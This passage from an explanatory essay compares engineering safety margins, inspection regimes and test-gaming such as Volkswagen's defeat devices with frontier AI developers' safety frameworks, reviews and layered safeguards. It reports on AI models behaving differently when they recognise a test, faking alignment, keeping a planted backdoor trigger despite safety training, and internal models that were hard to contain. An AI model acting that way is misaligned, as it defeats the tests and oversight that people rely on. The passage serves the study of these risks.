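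A lenient checker can also be much better than none. Barahona and colleagues estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be with a single inspection firm, and that scrapping the tests would raise that figure to 56%. So the competing stations still prevent a good deal of pollution. A government that banned private inspectors before it had replacements could make buildings less safe.

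Some private checkers have a financial reason to be strict. In England the National House Building Council, an early private inspector, sells inspections together with warranties on new homes. If it overlooks a defect, it may have to pay for the repair, as the Hartford company paid for boilers its inspectors had passed. The panel saw this logic but had also heard that providers use the warranty fee to subsidise cheap inspections, and that they combine two sets of checks, each of which should catch the other's mistakes.

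Gas and electrical installers in England go further and certify their own work. The panel calls this the clearest example of self-certification working, because licensing bodies regularly reassess the installers. It contrasts this with later schemes for other trades, where oversight varied and faulty work such as badly fitted insulation led to serious illness and deaths. Good re-checking can make up for a lack of independence when the job is small and similar from one house to the next. Re-checking would be harder to rely on for a one-off bridge, where the reviewer may be the only other person who does the calculations.

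Public checkers can have conflicts of interest too. The Building Safety Regulator decides on higher-risk buildings and also oversees the whole inspection system, including its own work. The panel thought the government should consider splitting these jobs between two bodies.

### Four questions to ask about a checker

These questions apply to anyone who approves a design or product on the public's behalf, including the outside reviewers of AI developers.

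1. **Who chooses the checker?** If the firm under inspection does, find out how often firms change checkers after a bad result. A public body can choose instead, by lottery or published criteria, or give one checker a whole area.
2. **Who pays, and does the fee cover the work?** Ask how many hours and tests the fee buys, and get an independent estimate of what a proper check costs. If the fee is well below that, as it was in Gujarat, the checker is probably leaving something out. A central fund can pay a fixed rate so that nobody gains by haggling.
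3. **Who re-checks the checker?** Someone with no stake in the first result should repeat a random sample, without warning and before the evidence changes or disappears from view.
4. **What does the checker lose by being wrong?** The fine calculation for builders applies to checkers too. If an inspector can keep a client worth £5,000 a year by ignoring a breach, and re-checkers would catch this one time in five, the penalty has to be more than £25,000. With rarer re-checks, many inspectors could not pay a large enough penalty, so the threat of losing their licence would have to do most of the work.

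## Testing whether a new rule reduces failures

A government that sets a sensible margin and appoints honest checkers may still need decades of collapse counts to know whether fewer structures fail, because collapses are so rare. Suppose a new rule halves a building's chance of collapse over fifty years, from 2% to 1%. If an investigator follows 1,000 buildings under the old rule and 1,000 under the new one for ten years, the expected number of collapses is four under the old rule and two under the new. There is still about a 27% chance that at least as many buildings will collapse under the new rule as under the old.

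### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Governments tend to pass safety rules just after a disaster, which makes almost any rule look effective. Suppose a region averages one building collapse a decade, has three in one decade by bad luck, and then passes a strict building code. It will probably have fewer collapses in the next decade even if every builder ignores the code.

In his testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the economist David Levine (2012) described the same problem in factories. Injury rates usually fall soon after a sharp rise, and a sharp rise often prompts an inspection. Inspections also change how plants record injuries. In the late 1980s OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported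 by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

Levine also did not take the low injury rates in OSHA's voluntary safety programme as evidence that it worked. A firm needs a below-average rate to join and stay in, so members would have low rates even if the programme did nothing. Other improvements often arrive alongside a rule too, as double hulls did with the common tanker rules, so a fall in failures may not be due to the rule.

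### Inspections by lottery

Drawing lots to decide which firms face a rule solves most of these problems. The two groups should then have the same history and luck on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the rule. The Gujarat audit experiment worked this way.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, though it did not intend this as an experiment. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to change how it records those claims. The table gives each estimated effect with its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

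| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | 9.4% lower | 2% to 16% lower |
| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | 8% to 40% lower |
| Employment | 2.7% higher | 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher |
| Payroll | 0.5% higher | 2% lower to 3% higher |
| Sales | 0.2% higher | 8.4% lower to 8.8% higher |

The evidence that inspections did not reduce employment is fairly strong, since a drop of more than about half a percent would fit the data badly. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because the data are consistent with a fall of 8%. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

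Levine estimated that each inspection saved very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, assuming that all injury costs fell by 26%. If they fell only as much as the number of injuries, the saving would be about $86,000.

The agency chose firms to inspect by lottery, but the researchers could not obtain the list it had drawn from. They instead matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one of similar size in the same industry and region. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate when it reviewed the study, though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

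### Where to send the inspectors

The same three researchers later found a set of random inspections with a complete list of the workplaces that could be picked. Between 1999 and 2014, OSHA surveyed workplaces in hazardous industries and each year listed about 3,500 with the highest injury rates, followed by about 7,000 with the next highest. Where a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software randomly picked which ones to inspect.

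*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over five years, a fall of 9%. At an estimated cost to society of about $54,000 per injury, each inspection saved about $130,000. By the end of the fourth year after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces it picked and 28% of those it did not. Being picked lowered serious injuries by just under 4%, and the 9% estimate is larger because it adjusts for this overlap.

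OSHA has too few inspectors to visit most workplaces, so its choice of which to inspect matters a great deal. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted an inspection would prevent the most. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The researchers built the models on half the workplaces and tested them on the other half, 250 times, so that a model could not score well by memorising the data it was built on.

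One likely reason for the gain is that OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, which favours small ones for inspection. Suppose one plant has 50 workers and ten serious injuries per 100 workers a year, while another has 500 workers and six per 100. The small plant ranks higher, although it has five injuries a year and the large one has 30. An inspection that prevents 9% of them would avert about 0.5 injuries a year at the small plant and 2.7 at the large one. Inspecting a large plant probably takes longer, so the gain would be smaller per hour of an inspector's time than per inspection.

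### Florida's building code

Regulators can't assign building codes at random, but a code applies from a fixed date, so researchers can compare houses finished shortly before and after that date, which stand on the same streets and face the same storms. Florida adopted a statewide code in 2001 after Hurricane Andrew exposed decades of bad construction. It required stronger connections between roof and walls, thicker roof decking and, in some areas, windows that resist flying debris.

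Simmons, Czajkowski and Done used ten years of insurance records and found that Florida's statewide building code cut windstorm losses by up to 72% (*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, 2018). In *Building for Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), they explain that houses built to the code suffered 53% less damage, and that the total reaches 72% because their owners also made fewer claims. The records covered about an eighth of Florida's homes and included 593,663 claims (*Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, The Journalist's Resource).

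The three researchers estimate that the code saves between a little over $2 and nearly $8 for each extra dollar of building cost, depending on the data and method. The abstract of the 2018 paper gives $6, with the cost recovered in about eight years. Seven hurricanes struck Florida between 2001 and 2010, and the code would have saved less in a quieter decade.

Comparing new houses with old ones can overstate a building code's effect, because roofs wear out and building methods change. Wolf and Takeuchi (2026), in *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?*, dealt with this by using only houses built within three years of the code change. They measured damage from Hurricane Irma in 2017 by searching aerial and satellite images for blue tarpaulins over broken roofs and by checking roofing permits. In the counties where the new code replaced the old Standard Building Code, 6.8%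 of houses built just before the change had damage, against 4.0% of those built just after, a fall of 41%. After adjusting for location, type of house and the gradual improvement from one building year to the next, they estimated that the code itself reduced damage by about 22%, the figure given in Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026).

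The university also reports that damage was 27% less severe when it occurred. But the study's appendix shows that this estimate covers all 47,224 houses in one county's sample, including undamaged ones, so multiplying it by the 22% would count the same benefit twice. Other versions of the calculation, which use a wider range of building years or leave out houses known only from permits and satellite images, give reductions of 38% to 45%.

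These effects are smaller than 72%, partly because age explains less of them. The studies also measured different things, since a tarpaulin shows only roof damage from one storm, while an insurance claim can include everything rain ruined indoors. A rough check suggests that the code's value depends heavily on the weather. Damaged houses sold without repairs fetched about $29,400 less. If the code saved 1.5 houses in every 100 from that loss, it saved about $440 per house in Irma, against an average cost of $4,930.

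Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2017) found in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* that places with better ratings for adopting and enforcing codes had losses a further 15% to 25% lower.

### A new code can be weaker than the old one

An investigator has to read both the old and new codes before comparing houses built under them. For example, Dehring and Halek (2014), in *Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses?*, studied 264 homes on the barrier islands of Lee County, Florida, which Hurricane Charley hit in 2004. The county had joined the federal flood insurance programme twenty years earlier and adopted its building rules. In the zone where officials expected rising water but not breaking waves, damaged houses built under the federal rules had almost 57% more damage than similar houses built under the old county code.

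The federal rules had mostly lowered the requirements there. For 58 of the 85 newer houses whose requirements the researchers could compare, the federal minimum height was one to four feet lower than the county's, and some houses were allowed weaker foundations. The 57% figure is rough because only 13 houses in this comparison were built before the change.

Dehring and Halek also found a problem with cut-off dates. When Florida moved its coastal construction line inland in 1991, the county issued 23 permits that year for land on the seaward side, all before the new line took effect. Builders who hurry to beat a deadline may have the weakest designs. In that case the last houses built under the old rule would be worse than usual, and the new rule would look more effective than it is. An investigator can check for a jump in permits and leave out the months around it.

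### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused a failure but did not, such as a crack that an inspector finds in time. Counting near misses can show whether a new rule reduces failures years before counting collapses can. Suppose inspectors find 50 dangerous cracks for every collapse. In the example of 1,000 buildings under each rule, they would expect to find 200 cracks under the old rule and 100 under the new one. Chance would almost never produce or hide a difference that large.

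The test works only if inspectors look equally hard in both groups, because a rule that improves reporting can make near misses seem more common, as OSHA's fines did with injuries. The cracks counted must also be the kind that leads to collapse. Counting cracks in tanker plating would have suited the common rules, which were partly about fatigue, but counting visible damage to Los Angeles steel frames before 1994 would not have revealed the problems with their welds.

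### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Firms that know how a regulator measures success can improve their results on that measure without improving anything else. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had cheated on nitrogen oxide tests in 11 million vehicles. It had fitted them with defeat devices, which detected when a car was being tested and cut its emissions only during the test.

The operations researchers Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra already had data that such devices could not distort. Roadside sensors in Europe had measured the exhaust of 288,350 passing vehicles between 2000 and 2012, while the European Union kept tightening its limits. They combined these readings with prices, engine power and the number of rival models, as Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes. Cheating was more likely where competition was fiercer,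 and each 1% tightening of the limit raised the probability of cheating by 1.72%. Carmakers tended to comply on expensive cars, whose profits could cover the cost, and on low-powered ones, whose buyers cared less about acceleration.

Roadside readings show which cars pollute too much but not why, so Hu and Chopra inferred the cheating from a statistical model. But the fine calculation predicts the same effect of tighter limits. Suppose builder B faces a £35m fine and a 5% chance of detection. It gains £1.62m by ignoring the £3.22m standard, which is less than the expected fine of £1.75m, so it obeys. If the government raises the standard to £4.22m, the gain from cheating rises to £2.46m, which is more than the expected fine. B spends nothing on margin, and its building's chance of collapse rises from 0.4% to 2%.

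After the scandal, the European Union doubled its limit and introduced a new test. Hu and Chopra's model predicts that the looser limit would cut cheating by 9% to 11% in the short term, and Chopra would tighten it again once regulators could detect cheats. But loosening the limit alone is a poor remedy because it can raise average emissions. Suppose half of all cars meet a limit of 80 units and the rest emit 400, for an average of 240. If doubling the limit to 160 cuts the share of cheats from 50% to 45%, and honest carmakers' cars emit the full 160, the average rises to 268. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from the better test.

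### Signs of gaming

The clearest sign of gaming is a result that improves only under test conditions. A regulator can check by measuring the same product in ordinary use, without warning, and comparing the figure with the test result. Some gap is normal, since cars work harder on hills than in a laboratory. The gap is suspicious if it widens when the limit tightens, or if it is largest where complying costs the maker most, as with powerful cars that earn thin profits.

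Another sign to look for is bunching just inside a limit, including a gap just outside it like the one that exposed New York's garages. The absence of bunching can be informative too. Workplaces just above OSHA's cut-off for the high-injury list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than those just below it, so they had a reason to under-report. But Johnson and colleagues, in their online appendix, found no bunching of injury rates below the cut-off. Firms could hardly aim for it, because it usually changed from year to year and depended on injuries two years earlier. OSHA also audited a random sample of the reports.

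Workplaces above the cut-off that escaped inspection had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below it. OSHA did not tell firms they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so uninspected firms could not respond to the threat. A regulator that wants deterrence should therefore announce that inspections have become more likely, but keep the exact cut-off secret.

### When to revise or withdraw a rule

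A regulator should decide what would count as success before the rule starts, while nobody has a result to defend. The break-even point is a good place to start. In the two-builder example, the strict standard adds £3.22m of margin to a building whose collapse would cost £500m. The standard pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of collapse by at least 0.64 percentage points, from 2% to 1.36%.

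| Finding at the review | Response |
|---|---|
| Failures fell by more than the break-even amount | Keep the rule, and consider whether more margin would also pay |
| No clear fall, but the range still includes the break-even amount | Keep the rule and collect more data, including near misses |
| The whole range lies below the break-even amount | Check whether firms complied; if they did, withdraw the rule |
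| Official results improved but independent measurements did not | Change the test before changing the limit |
| Failures or damage increased | Suspend the rule and restore the previous one |

The second row is easy to mistake for the third. Wolf and Takeuchi found no clear benefit from the 2007 and 2010 editions of Florida's code, but only about 2% of the houses they compared had any damage, so they could have missed a useful improvement. An increase in damage needs a quicker response, because a weak rule can be worse than none. This also happens in some models of competing AI developers.

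A new rule needs more than one review because its effect can fade. Florida's energy code seemed to save both electricity and gas when researchers looked at three years of bills. Kotchen (2015), in *Do Building Energy Codes Have a Lasting Effect on Energy Consumption?*, examined eleven years of bills for the same houses and found a lasting saving only for gas.

Besides the break-even point and the review dates, the regulator should write down which outcome it will measure, who will collect the data, which firms or buildings it will use for comparison, and how it will treat missing records. Johnson and colleagues published such a plan in July 2015. To choose their statistical method, they hid from themselves which workplaces OSHA had picked, assigned imaginary inspections at random 500 times, and looked for the method that most reliably found that these had no effect. They later found minor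 mistakes and some peculiarities of the programme in 2002 and 2003, and posted a corrected plan in January 2016. The plans also included the effects on business, which they left out of the paper, and anyone who compares the documents can see that omission and ask about it.

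## The safety margins of frontier AI developers

Regulators can judge a building code by counting damaged roofs, but they have no such count for the harms that most worry developers of advanced AI, such as a model helping a small group make a biological weapon, because nothing of that kind has happened on a large scale. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, manage these dangers through frontier safety frameworks. Each company writes and can revise its own framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do when they appear.

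### What a margin means for an AI model

The closest thing to an engineer's safety margin is the gap between a model's measured ability and the level its developer considers dangerous. That gap shrinks as models improve, so the time between tests matters too. Safeguards add another margin, the effort needed to get past the filters that block dangerous answers or to steal the model. All of this depends on how reliable the tests are.

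Anthropic's first framework, its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, required tests to leave a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. A model that passed should have needed about six times more effective compute to become dangerous.

The faster AI progresses, the sooner such a buffer runs out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates normal progress with a ninefold rise in effective compute each year. At that pace a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months, so a company that tests every six months would catch the model before the buffer ran out. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace, effective compute would rise 81-fold each year and the buffer would run out after about five months, a month before the next test.

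The reliability index also depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose testers score a model's ability at 100 and put the dangerous level at 150, with standard deviations of 20 and 15. The index is 2.0, which means a 2.3% chance that the model is already dangerous. If the testers prompted the model badly and its real average is 120, the index falls to 1.2 and the chance rises to about 12%. Anthropic (2026) admitted in a review of its first year under the policy that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or having it reason step by step.

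### Where the comparison with engineering fails

The scores in that example are invented, and nobody could replace them with real ones, because AI developers have no common unit for danger. Engineers can measure both load and strength in tonnes. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it meets that threshold.

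The load on a model's safeguards also adapts to them, unlike the load a storm puts on a building. People who want to misuse a model try one trick after another until something works. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

Developers also cannot calibrate their safety margins. American code-writers could measure the reliability of existing floors and beams because thousands of them had stood for decades. AI developers replace their models within months, and each generation can do things the last could not. The absence of disasters so far is weak evidence of a good margin, because systems with poor margins can also go without failing, as most badly built houses do.

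In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right size. In the same update it admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer. Since nobody could measure the buffer, the company lost little real margin by deleting it. But engineers usually treat ignorance as a reason for a larger margin. ASME, for example, let designers use a smaller factor once detailed analysis had replaced "lack of knowledge".

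### Three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated buffer | No number; a risk report every three to six months | No number | Tests set to give early warning; no fixed number |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
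| If rivals are less careful | Makes no promise to delay unless it has a clear lead | May lower its requirements, on conditions | Its own measures may depend on others adopting similar ones |

All three companies leave the final decision to their own managers. Anthropic also requires approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose the same danger.

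OpenAI added its clause in the 2025 rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework*. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI set conditions for using the clause. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium". That contrast overstates the change, because the old ratings measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new ones measure a model's ability before safeguards are applied.

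Anthropic's commitments about rivals cover two main situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors have good safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. The policy contains no firm promise if a rival is close behind and careless, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing then too. Builder B undercuts builder A in this same situation, and the American Bureau of Shipping was in it when it loosened its tanker rules.

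### What changed in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Change | Effect on the margin | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds the clause about rivals | Weaker | A rival's release can change the risk the world already faces |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Weaker | Usage rules and monitoring can deal with it |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft |
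| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and reviews some internal uses of its models | Stronger | Large internal deployments can be dangerous too |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to hold back whatever others do | Weaker | If careful developers pause alone, careless ones set the pace |
| February 2026 | Anthropic starts publishing regular risk reports | Stronger | More openness about its decisions |
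| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its test for automated AI research | Later warning | The threshold should catch runaway acceleration, not a steady pace |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation within five months, which illustrates how little the companies agree on which risks to design for. Anthropic changed how its security standard treats insiders eight days before it first put that standard into force.

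The most important revision of Anthropic's safety policy came in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not protect the next level of model in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic cannot promise to follow those recommendations alone.

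The president of the American Bureau of Shipping made the same argument in 2003, when he said that any classification society reforming alone would fail. It is a reasonable account of the incentives. But it also means that Anthropic relaxed its promise because it changed its mind about how rivals would behave, without having learned more about the danger. By the test that engineers apply to a lower factor of safety, the reduction was not justified.

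Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's safety claims. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and a long reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei defends the rewrite as necessary for flexibility and lists actions that cost the company money, including strict biological filters, a delayed model and support for California's AI law. His list shows that Anthropic pays for some safety margin, but not how much it would pay if a competitor were about to overtake it.

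In July 2026, as Anthropic was approaching its research threshold, the company changed the wording so that the threshold would no longer count as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research a great deal but overall progress was merely holding steady. If the new wording was meant to avoid the threshold, as its timing might suggest, it failed within four months. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had judged its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below the threshold.

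### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice of July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. The code is unusual in explicitly requiring a safety margin. A developer that signs has to define what level of risk it will accept, then apply that limit with a margin that suits the risk and allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

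- the danger itself may grow, for example if a model's abilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because the tests did not bring out everything the model can do;
- the safeguards may fail, for example because someone finds a way around them.

These are close to the forms of margin an engineer would look for, but the code gives no figure and lets the developer set both the limit and the size of the margin. A signatory may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and the Commission can then question that judgement.

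California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The act does not set a maximum level of risk or a minimum level of safeguards.

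New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that follow California's approach instead, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Both states have done roughly what Parliament did with the load line in 1876, making each firm's choice public without setting a minimum.

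### Do self-written frameworks invite building to the minimum?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little in that document and put its more ambitious commitments elsewhere. This has happened to some extent. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework alongside its main policy, and Calvin complains that the compliance version contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules in May, while keeping its *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for practices that go beyond the law.

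The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion earns in less than an hour. Suppose strengthening a safeguard would delay a model by two months and cost that company $200 million. California's fine would not deter it from breaking its promise even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $300 million for this company, which would be enough to deter it if the chance of detection were above two-thirds.

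The best counter-argument is that AI companies compete for staff as well as customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. Shipyards had no such pressure from their staff, so there is some reason to expect AI companies to protect their safety margins better than tanker builders did.

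Anthropic has also met at least one voluntary goal early. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for breaking through its own biological-weapons filters that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. This is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because Anthropic chose the goal and the comparison and graded the result itself.

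The evidence suggests that companies have good reason to meet only the minimum in the documents that governments can enforce, and they set that minimum themselves by writing the documents. Their voluntary practices have so far gone further, but their promises have become more conditional on what rivals do. A regulator could look for something like bunching by comparing successive versions of companies' frameworks. If one company removes a requirement, several others soon do the same, and none can point to better tests or safeguards, competition is the likely cause.

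### Evidence on the margins themselves

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" in February to "low". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claim. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

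Most of the margin METR could see was therefore the gap between what the models could do and what would be dangerous, and each better model narrows that gap. A bridge with weak steel is similarly safe while traffic is light, but its owner should not plan to double the traffic.

METR's review was light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report gave METR a worse impression of the company's monitoring than the public evidence did, so readers of the public version would have overestimated this part of the safety margin.

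In November, METR followed with a deeper review of the danger that AI will speed up AI research too fast for anyone to manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers had extensive access to private data this time. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the public still has to rely on METR's word.

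Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers would meet some of the criteria that any checker should meet. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on such companies for their income. Anthropic still selects them, but since April 2026 the trust has had to approve them. Earlier in the year, METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents operating inside these companies without permission. If one checker examines everyone, no company gains by finding a milder checker, but all four took part voluntarily and could decline next time.

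Safeguards can also be missing where a company believes it has them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 11 months of contractor chats. Anthropic disclosed this itself in the August report. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than the general public, but the filters exist for rare cases.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their employers' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether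 to keep future models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Staff accounts contain no measurements, and worried staff are more likely to talk to reporters. But on 30 November Anthropic announced a step that is consistent with these accounts. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. No rule required the pause, which counts in favour of Amodei's view of his company, but no rule prevents Anthropic from resuming before the measures have caught up. The pause applies to general release, and Amodei still rejects a halt to development.

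### Whether the layers of protection fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards because any single one may fail. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on the safeguards failing independently. If each of ten methods has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, that chance is 10%, and using ten methods is no safer than using one.

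Even a little overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten methods, and that they otherwise fail independently. The chance of total failure is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if all their failures were independent. Los Angeles buildings with several steel frames had the same problem, because the frames shared a type of welded joint.

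Dung and Mai compare seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended. The methods include training on people's judgements of a model's answers, training on another AI's judgements, having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and directly altering a model's internal workings. They check each method against seven conditions in which it might fail. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these failure conditions, but with notable differences.

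Three of the conditions are sudden jumps in ability, models that learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, and developers who will not accept the "safety tax", meaning the performance or money given up to make a system safe. The last is ordinary commercial pressure. A developer that is short of time because a rival is about to release has the same reason to skimp on every safety method at once.

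The analysis rests on reasoning about how the methods work, so it can't supply the probabilities that the arithmetic needs. Dung and Mai cite some experimental support from Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to misbehave whenever it saw a particular trigger. Three standard methods together, including training on human feedback and training against hostile inputs, did not reliably remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment shows that the methods can fail together, but not how often they would fail with a fault that arose naturally.

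A developer adding a second safety method can gain more from a less reliable one if its failures overlap less with those of the existing method. Suppose the existing method fails in 10% of cases. If the second method fails in 5% of cases, all within that 10%, both fail 5% of the time. If it fails in 20% of cases, independently of the first, both fail only 2% of the time. Unfortunately, the methods that are easiest to combine all fit the usual way of training models. Scientist AI, one of the most different proposals, would explain and predict but not pursue goals. It would need new designs and much more research.

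Dung and Mai left out monitoring, outside testing and government controls, which may fail for different reasons and so could add more protection as extra layers. Some of the arguments in Anthropic's risk report, by contrast, could fail for the same reason. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its alignment tests make serious hidden misalignment unlikely. Both claims become weaker if models behave better when they recognise a test.

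### AI as a normal technology

Some researchers think this approach prepares for the wrong problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before a new method makes much difference. They think most of the risk arises when AI is put to use, and that ordinary regulation can address it at that stage.

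Narayanan and Kapoor point to medicine, where American regulators supervise devices, and to the rules that curbed automated trading after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. They also show why caution in such fields is sensible. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's own tests, partly because the data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. They warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

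The essay offers little support for letting developers set their own limits. Its examples of successful regulation are minimum standards that an outside body enforces, usually for one use at a time. Such standards could work well for AI in hospitals, cars or banks.

Rules that apply only when an AI product goes on sale miss the earlier use of AI inside the companies that make it. A hospital needs years to change its routines, but a developer can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, before any product regulator sees it. On Calvin's list, Anthropic's Claude already leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei did not dispute the figure and called it ordinary business. If the serious risks arise during this internal use, these rules come too late, and the margin that matters is the one a company keeps for models it has not released.

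## What formal models of AI competition say about which rules would help

AI companies watch their rivals when choosing the margin for their unreleased models, and nobody can randomly assign them to different rules to see what happens. Economists and philosophers have instead built formal models of the competition. As in the two-builder example, each player does whatever suits it best, given what the others do. The advice drawn from these models depends heavily on assumptions about who can cause a disaster and what rivals can see.

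### The original race

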